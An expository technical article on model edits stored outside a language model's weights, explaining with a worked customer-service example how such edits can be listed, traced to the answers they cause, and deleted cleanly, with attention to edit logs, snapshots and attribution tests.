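# Inspecting, tracing and undoing language-model edits stored outside the weights

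## What an edit outside the weights is, and what it means to list, trace and undo one

A language model is a program that continues text, one word or piece of a word at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed once the model is in use. The weights contain no table of facts that someone could open and correct. If they lead a model to name a prime minister who has since left office, it will keep naming that person until somebody intervenes. Training a new model would fix the error but is expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of training one model, LLaMA, at more than $2.4 million.

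An edit is a requested change in a model's behaviour, usually a prompt and the new answer it should get. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". This edit should also change the answer to a rephrased question, and to a true-or-false question about whether Theresa May is the prime minister, without affecting questions about other countries. An edit's scope is the set of queries it is meant to affect. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, which is one reason edits go wrong.

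A weight edit changes the weights of the base model, which is the model with its original weights and no edits applied. The alternative is to leave those weights unchanged and put the edit in an external store, which is any structure outside the base weights that holds edits and that the system consults at each query. Each item in a store is an entry, and an entry fires when the lookup selects it and applies it to a query. Entries and edits need not match one to one. In one experiment, Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 edits and ended up with 137 entries.

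Weight edits are appealing largely because they add no work at query time. But in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that such methods consistently harmed the model's core abilities, and that a simple system that looks up the new facts as text did better in every condition they tried. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) classes query-time stores as retrieval augmentation rather than editing and leaves them out of its comparison, though it also lists one of them, GRACE, under methods that add memory to a model. The label matters little to someone who has to correct a deployed system, since the wrong answer changes either way.

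### Four kinds of external store

The simplest store holds edits as sentences. In Mitchell and colleagues' SERAC, a small trained classifier scores the query against every stored edit. If the best score reaches 0.5, a second small model answers from that edit; otherwise the base model answers. Later systems drop the second model and put the text into the base model's prompt. IKE (in-context knowledge editing), from Zheng, Li and colleagues' *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (2023), adds the new fact to the prompt with up to 32 worked examples and leaves the model to determine whether the query is in scope. MeLLo, which *MQuAKE* (2023) introduced, breaks a question into subquestions, drafts an answer to each, fetches the closest stored fact and prompts the model to check whether it conflicts with the draft. A more recent system, from He, Song and Sun's *Knowledge Updating?*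 (2025), fetches candidate texts, prompts the model to check whether they are relevant, and sends the query through alone if they are not.

A codebook works inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns the text into activations, long lists of numbers that it passes to the next layer. GRACE, a method by Hartvigsen and colleagues, attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry has a key (an activation to compare queries with), a value (the activation to substitute) and a radius (the distance from the key within which the entry applies). For each query, the system finds the key nearest to the query's activation. If the activation is within that key's radius, the value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer computes its output as usual.

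An adapter is a small trained add-on to a layer. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes SoLA, a method that trains a separate adapter for each edit, freezes it, and stores it under a key taken from the edited prompt. A query switches on the adapter with the nearest key if the distance to that key is below a fixed threshold of 0.01. An edit with several prompts has several keys leading to the same adapter.

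A side memory is an added block of parameters that stores many edits together. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies one weight matrix from a middle-to-late layer and trains the edits into the copy. For each query, it measures how far the copy's output differs from the original's and uses the copy if the difference is large enough. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a block of zeros and lets each edit change only some of its columns. It keeps a pattern of active positions for every edited prompt, compares the query's pattern with all of them, and switches on the columns of the best match if the overlap is high enough.

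Researchers judge all of these by three measures, under slightly varying names:

- Reliability: the edited prompt gets the new answer.
- Generality: rephrasings of the prompt get it too. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts questions whose answer follows from the new fact.
- Locality, or specificity: unrelated queries get the answer that the base model would have given.

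The kinds of store differ considerably on these measures. In the WISE paper's test of 1,000 edits to a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, GRACE scored 0.93 on reliability, 1.00 on locality and 0.08 on generality, while WISE scored 0.77, 1.00 and 0.72. WISE's shared block of parameters lost more edits than GRACE's codebook of separate entries, but coped far better with rephrasing. None of the three measures involves removing an edit, so a store could score perfectly on all of them and still offer no way to undo a single correction.

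### Listing, tracing and deleting

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant on a language model that it cannot retrain. Over two years, its staff have stored 1,000 corrections, numbered in the order they made them. Correction 417 gives customers 60 days to ask for a refund, but the real period is 30 days. Without a correction, the base model answers 14 days, which was the rule when its training data was collected. A customer now presents a 50-day-old receipt and a screenshot of the assistant's answer.

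The staff first need a complete list of the edits in force, meaning every edit that can still change an answer, in a form that a person can check. An incomplete list may omit the wrong refund period. They also need to trace the answer "60 days" to correction number 417, or establish that no edit was involved and that the fault lies with the base model. And they need to delete number 417 so that the other 999 corrections go on working as though it had never existed.

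Deleting an edit depends on being able to list and trace it. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) made this point about companies that hold personal data: a company cannot delete a user's data if it does not know where the data is, so any workable duty to delete also requires the company to keep records.

Garg and colleagues also showed why erasing an item is not enough to delete it. If a server stores files side by side and wipes one, the gap still reveals the missing file's size and perhaps its owner. They therefore proposed a "leave-no-trace" standard, which compares the real system with an imaginary one that never received the data. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) had already set a similar test for machine learning, which requires the model after deletion to have the same probability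 distribution as one trained from scratch without the deleted item.

The same idea carries over to edits. Let H be the full history of edits in order, and let e be the edit to remove. Deletion is clean if, for every input x and every output y,

P(y | x, delete(build(H), e)) = P(y | x, build(H without e))

The left side describes the system that received e and later lost it, and the right side describes a system with the same history, except that nobody ever made e. The comparison uses probabilities because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and because building a store often involves chance. GRACE, for example, starts each value from random numbers. Any remaining difference between the two sides is a residual effect. Ginart and colleagues note that one can relax the requirement and ask only that the difference stay below some bound.

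A clean deletion, by this definition, doesn't guarantee a correct answer, or even the base model's answer. With number 417 gone, a question about refunds may trigger the next closest stored correction. The deletion is still clean, though the result can look like a fault, because a store that had never held number 417 would do the same. If no other correction fires, the customer gets the base model's answer, "14 days". The deletion is clean in this case too, but the answer is wrong, so the staff still have to write a new correction.

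The definition is also limited to behaviour. Garg and colleagues require the contents of memory to match as well, so an adapter left on a disk with no key leading to it would satisfy the equation but fail their test. The equation seems to be enough for a wrong refund period, but it would not be if number 417 had contained a customer's home address. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, argue that deletion and privacy are separate requirements, and they show that data structures which do not reveal the order of past operations meet their version of the deletion requirement.

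### Three ways of going back

The word "undo" covers operations of very different difficulty. Undoing the latest edit is easy if someone saved a copy of the store just before the edit was made. Nothing else has changed since, so restoring the copy gives exactly the system that would have existed without the edit.

Snapshot restore does the same over a longer stretch. The shop could return its whole store to its state before number 417, but this would also discard the 583 corrections that came after. The shop wants selective removal, which takes out number 417 and keeps all the others.

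One method of selective removal, replay, is clean by definition. The shop rebuilds the store from a log with number 417 left out, which computes the right-hand side of the equation directly. Ginart and colleagues observe that every learning method allows this kind of deletion, by retraining on the remaining data, and that the difficulty is the amount of computation required. Replay takes far less computation for a store than for a whole model, but it only works if the shop has kept the log.

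*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a model whose weights have been edited, when neither the original weights nor the full edit history is available. Earlier work could remove all the edits at once, including the good ones. Jiang and colleagues try to reverse only chosen edits. They aim to bring answers on those facts close to the original model's, while keeping answers on the remaining edited facts close to the edited model's. This is a weaker standard than equality, but a reasonable one because they have no original to compare with. The owner of an external store still has the base model and can compare against it.

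### Why an empty store does not settle the matter

The strongest guarantee of an external store is that, if the weights are untouched and the store is empty, the system returns exactly the base model's output. Mitchell and colleagues include this in their definition of SERAC. A GRACE layer with no keys has nothing to match, so the original layer runs as usual. MEMOIR's block of zeros adds zero to every output, and WISE's side memory begins as an exact copy of the original, so a query gets the same result through either. MeLLo is a partial exception. Even with no facts stored, it has the model split up questions and draft answers in steps, so the result may differ from the model's direct answer.

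The guarantee covers only the removal of all edits together. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes add-on parameters, including WISE, as a "modular and reversible" way to store memory. This is true of the block as a whole, since discarding it restores the original model. But the shop wants to remove one correction, number 417, and keep the other 999. Deleting that entry is enough only if storing it changed nothing else.

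Adding or removing a sentence in a plain list leaves the others unchanged. Ginart and colleagues call methods of this type lazy because the methods put off computation until a query arrives. Their example is nearest-neighbour search, where deletion is trivial. SoLA's frozen adapters are almost as independent of one another, since later edits change neither the adapters nor their keys.

Side memories are at the other extreme, because they don't store each edit as a separate entry that can be removed. WISE divides its edits into groups, trains each group on a random portion of the parameters, and then merges the results into one block. If each group may change a fifth of the parameters, any two groups will have about 4 per cent of the block in common, and edits within a group will share all of their parameters. The threshold for sending a query to the side memory also depends on the whole collection,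 because it is the lowest score that any edit has produced so far.

Deleting an entry from a codebook does not always undo all the effects of an edit. GRACE keeps its entries in a table and finds them by nearest-neighbour search, but adding an edit can also widen or narrow the radius of an existing entry. Suppose that number 417 landed close to an earlier correction about exchanges, and that GRACE shrank the older entry's radius to make room. Deleting the row for number 417 would not restore that radius. Some questions about exchanges that the older correction used to catch would now go to the base model, and no row in the table would show why.

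## Keeping a record of edits that a person can read

If the shop kept its 1,000 corrections in a GRACE codebook, it couldn't read them off a printout of the table. The printout would probably have far fewer than 1,000 rows because of the way GRACE writes to the table, and no row would contain a word about refunds because of what GRACE writes there.

### How GRACE turns edits into entries

GRACE makes an edit only when the model has answered a prompt wrongly. It takes the prompt's activation at the chosen layer and finds the nearest existing key. Call the distance between the two d, the radius of the nearest entry r, and the radius that GRACE gives to new entries r₀. In the algorithm that Hartvigsen and colleagues published, one of three things then happens:

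- Add: if d is greater than r + r₀, or if the codebook is empty, GRACE creates an entry. The prompt's activation becomes the key, the radius is r₀, and GRACE trains a new value until the model gives the requested answer.
- Expand: if d is at most r + r₀ and the nearest entry already produces the requested answer, GRACE creates nothing. It increases the existing radius to r + r₀, which brings the new prompt within reach.
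- Split: if d is at most r + r₀ but the answers differ, GRACE creates a new entry and sets both radii to d/2, so that the two regions meet without overlapping.

Suppose r₀ is 0.5 and the shop's correction number 203, which gives customers 45 days to exchange an item, has an entry with that radius. The activation for number 417, the wrong refund period, is 0.8 from that entry's key. This is less than 0.5 + 0.5 and the answers differ, so GRACE adds an entry for refunds and gives both entries a radius of 0.4. A few weeks later, a customer words the refund question differently and still gets the base model's "14 days". A member of staff who trusts number 417 stores "60 days" for the new wording too, as number 430. Its activation is 0.7 from the refund key, which is less than 0.4 + 0.5, but the answers match, so GRACE expands the refund entry's radius to 0.9 instead of adding an entry.

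The shop has now made three edits but has only two rows. Edit 430 has no row of its own because it only enlarged the radius of the refund entry, so deleting that entry would undo edit 430 too. The exchange entry's radius is 0.4, and nothing records that it used to be 0.5.

The staff also can't tell what a row covers from its radius alone. They need to know where the neighbouring keys are, because GRACE checks only the key nearest to a question. For example, a question might lie 0.6 from the refund key, which has a radius of 0.9, and 0.5 from the exchange key, which has a radius of 0.4. The exchange key is nearer, but the question is outside its radius, so it goes to the base model even though it is within the refund key's radius.

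A reader also can't work out an entry's history from its radius. Hartvigsen and colleagues describe a split as decreasing the older entry's radius, but their formula can also increase it. For example, if an earlier split left an entry with a radius of 0.2, a conflicting edit at a distance of 0.6 is close enough to cause another split, which raises the radius to 0.3.

### Why 1,000 edits can leave 137 entries

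Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three tasks. In zsRE, a set of factual questions, they corrected the answers of T5, a small question-answering model. In SCOTUS, they corrected a BERT classifier that sorts US Supreme Court documents by topic. In the hallucination task, they edited GPT2-XL to replace false sentences in biographies with the corresponding sentences from Wikipedia.

| Task | Edits | Entries | Edits per entry |
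|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 1,000 | 137 | 7.30 |
| SCOTUS | 381 | 252 | 1.51 |
| Hallucination | 1,392 | 1,341 | 1.04 |

Much of the difference comes from how often answers repeat. Each entry gives one answer, so a codebook needs at least as many entries as there are different answers. In the hallucination task, every replacement is a unique sentence, and almost every edit needs its own entry. SCOTUS has only 11 topics, so 11 entries could in principle have been enough. But Hartvigsen and colleagues suggest that one key is less likely to serve several documents because each document contains many sentences.

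The zsRE figure is less impressive than it looks because the 1,000 edits are five rephrasings each of 200 questions. GRACE was mostly absorbing repeated versions of the same request. But with only 137 entries for 200 questions, at least 63 questions have no entry of their own and depend on one that GRACE created for a different question with the same answer. Someone looking for the entry that corrects one of those 63 would find one made for a different question.

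The starting radius also affects the number of entries. Hartvigsen and colleagues used 0.5 for the zsRE result. When they used 0.1 for a speed test on the same kind of model, 5,000 edits produced about 4,500 entries. The shop could therefore make the table easiest to read, with nearly one row per edit, by keeping the radii small. But each row would then catch fewer rephrasings, so the corrections would be less useful to customers.

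### Finding out what an entry does

Anyone who opens a text store like SERAC's can read the edits in it. One entry might be the sentence "Customers have 60 days to ask for a refund", and a manager with no technical training could see that it is wrong. An entry in the T5 codebook consists of 1,537 numbers: 1,024 for the key, 512 for the value and one for the radius. The manager couldn't tell from these numbers which question produced the key or what answer the value leads to.

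Hartvigsen and colleagues nevertheless count inspection among GRACE's main advantages. They argue that changes to a model's weights are hard to trace, whereas one can examine a codebook directly to see which predictions come from each value. They are right, but the staff have to do this by experiment, running prompts through the model, noting which entry fires for each one, and reading the answers. In a model that generates text, GRACE replaces only the activation of the prompt's last token (a word or piece of a word). The earlier words still influence what the model writes, so the staff have to test each value together with a prompt.

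Hartvigsen and colleagues ran such an experiment on T5. They made a sequence of 1,000 edits and held out other rephrasings of the questions. After every edit, they passed the whole held-out set through the model and recorded which key, if any, matched each question. When a key matched, it usually led to the right answer, but many questions matched no key. With a starting radius of 0.1, the codebook grew to 547 entries and eventually matched 60 per cent of the held-out set. Larger starting radii gave fewer entries, each matching more questions.

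The average number of held-out questions per key levelled off as editing went on, but the number stayed steady for some keys and varied widely for others. Hartvigsen and colleagues took this as a sign that maintaining the codebook can have "big ripple effects". For the shop, this means a row's description can go out of date when somebody edits a neighbouring row. A note such as "row 88 handles refund questions" needs a date, and the staff need to repeat the test after later edits.

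To label each key, the researchers also needed the original questions and the right answers, which were not in the codebook. With only its table of numbers, they would have had to guess which prompts to try. The test questions were all rephrasings of questions in the dataset, so the results can't show which unrelated questions a key might match by accident.

Storing the requested answer as text in each codebook entry would be a small change to the format, and it would help the shop's staff. They would see "60 days" in the refund row, though not the question that goes with it. At one point, Hartvigsen and colleagues write a new entry with the requested answer as a fourth item, beside the key, value and radius.

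Readable text has limits too. The sentence about refunds doesn't show which questions will trigger it, because in SERAC that depends on a trained classifier. The staff would still need test questions to find out whether asking about exchanges also triggers the entry, though they could use its wording to choose what to ask. SoLA's adapters are as opaque as GRACE's values, and a side memory such as WISE has no separate row for each edit, so its edits can only be listed in a separate record.

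### What to write down for each edit

An edit log is a dated record of every edit that somebody makes, changes or removes, and the shop keeps it separate from the edit store. The fields below would let the staff answer the questions that they can't answer from a codebook alone. The last column shows a possible record for number 417.

| Field | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which edit is this? | 417 |
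| Prompt and target | What should change, and to what? | "How long do I have to ask for a refund?" → "60 days" |
| Author and reason | Who wanted the change, and why? | Support team; email about holiday returns |
| Time | When did it take effect, and after which other edits? | 3 March, 10:42; after 416 |
| Base model version | Which model does the entry belong to? | Version 2 |
| Entries touched | Which rows did the edit add or change? | Added row 88; changed row 61 |
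| Old radii | What were the changed rows like before? | Row 61: 0.5 |
| Edit it replaces | Which earlier correction should no longer apply? | None |

The reason often matters more than the correction. Here it suggests that somebody turned a temporary holiday offer into a permanent rule, so the staff should look for other corrections based on the same email. The time matters for GRACE because the order of edits affects the result. If edit 430 had come before edit 417, GRACE would have stored a different key for refunds and might have set different radii.

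The model version matters because a key is an activation, and a new base model will generally produce different activations for the same question. If the shop changes models, its old keys will no longer match the questions they were made for. The shop can move text entries to the new model unchanged, but it has to rebuild a codebook, which it can do only if it has kept the prompts and targets.

The last three fields record information that the codebook does not keep. Edit 430 has no row of its own, but its record would list row 88 under "entries touched" and 0.4 under "old radii". The staff could learn only from these fields that the refund entry contains two requests.

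The final field prevents an error that is easy to overlook. If the staff discover the mistake and store "30 days" under exactly the same prompt as number 417, the distance d between the new key and the old one is zero. Because the answers differ, the published rule splits that distance and gives both entries a radius of d/2, which is also zero. GRACE applies an entry only when the distance to its key is smaller than its radius, so neither entry would work, and the customer would again get the base model's "14 days". A particular implementation may handle this case separately, but staff who have recorded that the new edit replaces number 417 know to remove the old entry first.

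### When the answer serves as the identifier

Even an identifier, seemingly the simplest of these fields, can go wrong, as one widely available package shows. *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models* describes EasyEdit, an open-source package that runs about a dozen editing methods, including GRACE. In March 2024 EasyEdit gained a rollback command for undoing one edit without losing the earlier ones. The command takes an "edit key", which by default is the new answer the edit was meant to produce. To undo edit 417, the shop would therefore enter "60 days" rather than the edit's number.

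Now suppose that another correction, this one right, gives customers 60 days to report a faulty item. Both edits have the same edit key. The guide doesn't explain which of them the command would remove, or whether it would remove both. The staff could undo the good correction while trying to undo the bad one, and the request wouldn't show which one they meant.

Repeated answers are common enough for this to matter. The 1,000 zsRE edits have at most 137 different answers, an average of more than seven edits per answer. The problem is worse on SCOTUS, where 381 edits share 11 possible topics, about 35 edits per topic. An answer there doesn't identify a single entry either, because the codebook has 252 entries for those topics, about 23 per topic. The default would work on the hallucination task, where each answer is a different sentence, but the staff would have to supply the whole sentence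 to identify an edit.

The word "default" allows for a better key. But EasyEdit's *Editor*, the reference page for the command that makes an edit, lists no argument for an identifier, an author, a reason or a time. The listed arguments are the prompt, the new answer, the old answer, several kinds of test question and two settings. The command returns test scores and the edited model. The shop would have to assign the number 417 itself and keep its own record of what it refers to. Other methods in the package offer even less, since a 2026 version of the guide to EasyEdit still lists GRACE as the only method with rollback.

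### Logs and snapshots

The shop could save a snapshot of the whole store after every edit instead of recording each change, but this takes more space. GRACE's T5 codebook has 137 entries of 1,537 numbers each, or 210,569 numbers in total. At four bytes per number, a thousand copies of that size would take up about 842 megabytes. Early copies would be smaller because the codebook starts empty. If entries arrived at a steady rate, the total would be about half as large, or 422 megabytes. The true figure is probably between the two, because Hartvigsen and colleagues found in longer tests that codebooks grow more slowly as edits accumulate.

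A log can be far smaller. If each record includes one complete entry, either the one the edit created or a copy of the one it changed, a thousand records would contain 1,537,000 numbers and take up 6 megabytes. The old radii from splits would add a few kilobytes, and the prompt, answer, reason and other text would add another megabyte if they came to 1,000 characters per record.

Much of this is a precaution. Only 137 of the 1,000 edits created an entry, and according to the published algorithm the other 863 changed only a radius. For those, the log would need only the row number and the old and new radius, and the vectors in the whole log would then take up about as much space as one snapshot. But Hartvigsen and colleagues write elsewhere that an edit may also update an existing value, and keeping a copy of the old entry preserves that value if this happens.

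A modern computer could easily store either total, but the space needed for snapshots grows faster than the number of edits. When nearly every edit adds an entry, as in the hallucination task, each snapshot is larger than the one before. If the number of entries grew steadily, 1,392 snapshots would contain about 934,000 copies of entries, while a log would need 1,392.

Snapshots and logs also differ in how they can be used. By comparing two successive snapshots, the staff could see that row 61 had changed from 0.5 to 0.4, but not who had asked for the change or why. A log has this information, but to return to an earlier state they would have to work through its records one by one. The shop could combine the two by keeping a log and saving a snapshot after every 100 edits. Ten snapshots would take up at most 8.4 megabytes, and the staff could reach any state by loading one and applying at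 most 99 records. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) keeps a log of the text memory of AI agents and also saves a full snapshot at every write, which takes more storage but makes restoration fast.

A log of this kind is append-only, which means that nobody alters or erases old records, and a deletion is added as a new record. This protects the history, but the log also keeps a copy of everything the shop deletes from the store. The copy is useful when the deleted edit gave a wrong refund period. If an edit contained a customer's home address, however, the shop would also have to remove the address from the log and its snapshots, perhaps leaving the identifier and dates in place.

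### A version history for every entry

Google Cloud already sells a text store with a built-in history. The store is Memory Bank, which keeps facts for AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks. *Memory revisions* describes how the history works. Memory Bank was formerly part of Vertex AI Agent Engine and is now part of Google Cloud's Agent Platform. Google designed it for what an agent learns about its users rather than for corrections to a model, but the record-keeping problem is much the same.

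Each time someone creates, updates or deletes a memory, the service saves a revision that nobody can alter. The revision has its own identifier, the time of the change, an expiry date and the resulting text, which is empty after a deletion. A user can list a memory's revisions and restore one by giving its identifier, which avoids the ambiguity of EasyEdit's default key.

Memory Bank also shows that a list of entries can differ from a list of edits, even when every entry is a readable sentence. It can extract facts from a conversation and merge them with existing memories, so one memory may combine information from several sources. A revision made this way includes both the newly extracted text and the merged result, so the steps stay visible. Users can label a revision, for example with the identifier of its source, and filter a memory's revisions by label. The documented fields don't include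 an author or a reason, though labels could hold both.

The service keeps a history of each memory but not of the whole store, and the documented command for listing revisions works on one memory at a time. To find everything that the mistaken email about holiday returns had changed, the shop would have to check each memory or consult its own log.

Restoring a revision in Memory Bank also returns the whole memory to an earlier state, so later changes to that memory disappear, while other memories stay as they are. Google's announcement, *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!*, compares this to "git revert", but that command in the version-control program Git undoes one chosen change and keeps the later ones.

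The history can also have gaps, because users can turn revisions off for the whole service or for a single request. When somebody deletes a memory, its revisions remain available for at most 48 hours. Otherwise they expire after 365 days unless the user chooses a different period. If the shop made its 1,000 corrections at a steady rate over two years, number 417 is about 14 months old. Under the default setting, the revision showing its original text would have expired two months before the customer arrived with the screenshot.

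## Tracing an answer to the edit that caused it

The customer's screenshot shows the answer "60 days" but not where it came from. The shop's staff suspect correction 417, and they can check by taking four steps in order:

1. Send the customer's exact question through the system and record which entry fires.
2. Disable that entry in a test copy, leaving the rest of the store as it was.
3. Rerun the question under the same sampling conditions.
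4. Compare the two answers.

If disabling the entry changes "60 days" to "14 days", the original answer depended on that entry. The test copy should match the store as it stood when the customer asked, because later edits may have changed which entries fire. The staff also need the same base model, instructions and earlier conversation. They should record the lookup during the rerun, since another entry may fire in place of the disabled one.

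The sampling conditions matter because a model often chooses each word partly at random, so its answer can change even if nobody has changed the store. Researchers usually avoid this with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. If the shop can't do that, it could ask the question 20 times with the entry and 20 times without it, and compare how often "60 days" comes up. In Yuan, Yao and colleagues' *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a model run without control over its randomness switched between right and wrong answers on 3 per cent of control questions given identical inputs.

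The staff should compare the number of days and ignore the wording. Using another language model as the judge can add errors. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) had a model grade two answers that meant the same thing to human readers, and the grades averaged 0.3 and 1.0 over ten runs.

### What the comparison establishes

It is easy to confuse three claims about an entry: that the lookup selected it, that it changed the answer, and that the answer would have been right without it. Recording the lookup establishes only that the system selected the entry. The staff need the rerun to find out whether it changed anything, and they need to know the shop's real policy to judge whether the other answer would have been right. In each row of this table, an entry fired:

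| Question | With the entry | With the entry disabled | Real policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to ask for a refund? | 60 days | 14 days | 30 days |
| Do you ship to Norway? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do you sell gift cards? | No | Yes | Yes |

The refund entry replaced one wrong answer with another. The Norway entry made no difference. The gift-card entry caused a wrong answer where the base model would have been right, so it is the only one of the three where deletion alone fixes the answer.

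*Kathleen Remembers* (2026) measures how often a stored fact makes a difference in a small model that writes text one byte at a time and has a separate memory. To find the source of each byte, the method erases every stored fact in turn and picks the one whose removal most lowers the model's score for that byte. This always identified the correct fact for bytes the model got right, but the model would have produced about one in 20 of those bytes without the memory. The shop's task is harder because it's tracing a wrong answer.

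### Reading a lookup trace

For a codebook such as GRACE, a trace should contain the chosen entry, its distance from the query and its radius. Real keys have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that the customer's question has the activation (0.3, 0.4), and that these are the three nearest entries:

| Row | Subject | Key | Distance | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
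| 88 | Refund period | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| 61 | Exchange period | (0.8, 0) | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| 12 | Delivery time | (0.3, 1.9) | 1.50 | 0.5 |

The distance to row 88 is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Row 88 fires because it is the nearest row and 0.5 is less than 0.9. If the staff disable it, row 61 becomes the nearest, but 0.64 is greater than 0.4, so nothing fires and the customer gets the base model's "14 days".

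The staff have traced the answer to row 88, but two edits contributed to that row. Number 417 created it, and number 430 later expanded its radius from 0.4 to 0.9. Without number 430, the question would have been outside the radius and the answer would have been "14 days". If number 430's prompt has the activation (0, 0.7), then without number 417, GRACE would have created a separate entry for number 430, with that activation as its key and a radius of 0.5. The customer's question is 0.42 from that key, so the answer would still have been "60 days". This customer's answer therefore depended on number 430, although anyone reading the row would probably blame number 417. To find which edit an answer depended on, the staff need the edit log so they can replay the edits, leaving out one at a time.

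A trace for SoLA contains the nearest key, its distance and the adapter linked to that key. In Luo and colleagues' design, the first edited layer determines whether the adapter is switched on, and the later edited layers use the same result, so one trace covers them all.

An accurate trace can still mislead if the lookup has changed since the edit. MELO, an earlier method, groups edits into clusters and chooses an adapter by finding the nearest cluster centre. It moves the centres as new edits arrive, so the same question may lead to different adapters at different times. Luo and colleagues tested this on the SCOTUS court documents by varying the cluster radius, which changed how often MELO moved its centres. They counted how many times the adapter chosen for a query differed from the one assigned during editing. These mismatches rose as the centres moved more often, and accuracy fell on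 both edited and unedited documents.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the moving centres, because the radius also determines the number of clusters. Luo and colleagues attribute part of the lost accuracy to repeated training of the same adapters. In their main comparison, MELO did almost as well as SoLA on the edited documents, scoring 0.96 against 0.97. Still, a mismatch could send the shop's staff to the wrong correction. The trace would correctly show which adapter fired, but that adapter might belong to a different edit. The staff can catch this by comparing the adapter that fires now with the one the log lists for that edit.

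### A separate pair for each edit

A store that never merges edits avoids the confusion between numbers 417 and 430. In *Initializing and Retrofitting Key-Value Adaptors for Traceable Model Editing*, Zhu, Lan and colleagues (2025) describe iReVa, a method that adds new key-value pairs to one layer of a model. The key starts as the activation of the edited prompt. The value starts as the numbers the model's final layer uses for the desired answer token, so at first it corresponds to a particular word or piece of a word. Optional training then adjusts the new pair while all earlier pairs stay frozen.

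When a query arrives, iReVa finds the pair whose key matches it best and applies that pair if the match exceeds a fixed margin. An edit has one pair for each token of its answer, about 2.7 on average for the zsRE questions. Each pair belongs to only one edit, so any pair that fires can be traced to the edit that created it.

After Zhu and colleagues made 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT2-XL, the model gave the new answer to 97.88 per cent of the edited prompts and 74.89 per cent of the rephrasings. In a withdrawal test, switching off an edit's pairs changed the answer 98.02 per cent of the time, which is further evidence of the link between a pair and its answer. That test started from known edits, but the shop has to start from a customer's question, which may match the wrong pair.

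After editing a Llama model, Zhu and colleagues found that its accuracy on a general exam was unchanged at 52.90 per cent. They suggest that no pair fired because the exam's instructions were so unlike the edited questions. This is plausible, but some pairs could also have fired, with gains and losses that cancelled out. A record of which pairs fired would have shown whether any had.

### A retrieved passage may go unused

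In a text store, a trace lists the passages that the system retrieved and put in the prompt, but the model can ignore them and answer from its weights. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens. They took answers containing a number that also appeared in the retrieved passages, replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and its weights if it repeated the original.

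Across six models, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the classifiable answers came from the model's own memory rather than the passage it was given. The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100 per cent of those answers, so a citation is poor evidence that the model used the passage. A standard automatic check of whether the passage agreed with the answer did no better than chance at identifying the answers from memory.

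The staff can use the same substitution on a suspect entry. They change "60 days" to "75 days" in a test copy and repeat the question. If the answer becomes "75 days", the model used the entry. If it stays at "60 days", the number came from another entry or from the weights.

Anyone running a substitution test should change every occurrence of the number, including any in a title. When Abbas and colleagues left titles unchanged, their measured rates roughly doubled because the original number still appeared there. The replacement should also be believable. Moving dates by two to five years gave a rate of 4.6 per cent on one model, while moving them by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3 per cent. The test may also be inconclusive. The largest model often gave the substituted number, then the one it had learned in training, and added that the source seemed wrong.

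### When two entries each suffice

Disabling one entry at a time is known as leave-one-out, and it fails if another entry contains the same information. Suppose the shop keeps its corrections as text. Number 417 is "Customers have 60 days to ask for a refund", and number 430 is "We accept refund requests for up to 60 days". The system retrieves both, along with number 203 about exchanges. Give an answer of "60 days" a score of 1 and any other answer a score of 0:

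| Entries in the prompt | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 417, 430 and 203 | 60 days | 1 |
| 430 and 203 | 60 days | 1 |
| 417 and 203 | 60 days | 1 |
| 203 | 14 days | 0 |

An entry's leave-one-out score is the score with all entries minus the score without that one. For numbers 417 and 430 this is 1 − 1 = 0, so the four-step procedure would miss both of the entries responsible. If the staff remove the two together, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1, which identifies the pair as the cause.

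A Shapley score, which comes from game theory, divides the credit instead. It is the average amount by which adding an entry raises the score, taken over every possible order of adding the entries. Three entries can be added in six orders. Number 417 comes before number 430 in three of them and raises the score from 0 to 1 each time, so its Shapley score is 3/6, or 0.5. Number 430 also gets 0.5, and number 203 gets 0 because it never changes the answer.

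Duplicates have a large effect in practice. Yuan and colleagues gave four models pages from long documents in which the same fact appeared more than once. They covered the passage that a benchmark listed as the source, then every copy they had found. Between 41 and 56 per cent of the originally correct answers stayed correct when only the listed passage was covered, but became wrong when the copies were covered too. The samples were small (25 to 32 questions per model), and the researchers had chosen inputs that contained a copy. But a store that several people edit could easily contain copies too.

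The shop could look for copies by disabling every entry containing "60 days", but this would also disable the valid correction about reporting faulty items. When Yuan and colleagues covered every other block of text that shared a key phrase or number with the source, only 27 per cent of those blocks were real copies. Having a model check each candidate raised this to 61 per cent, and covering the blocks it selected had 78 per cent of the effect of covering all the known copies. But the model missed many of the pages with copies, so an answer that doesn't change in this test may still depend on an entry that nobody has found.

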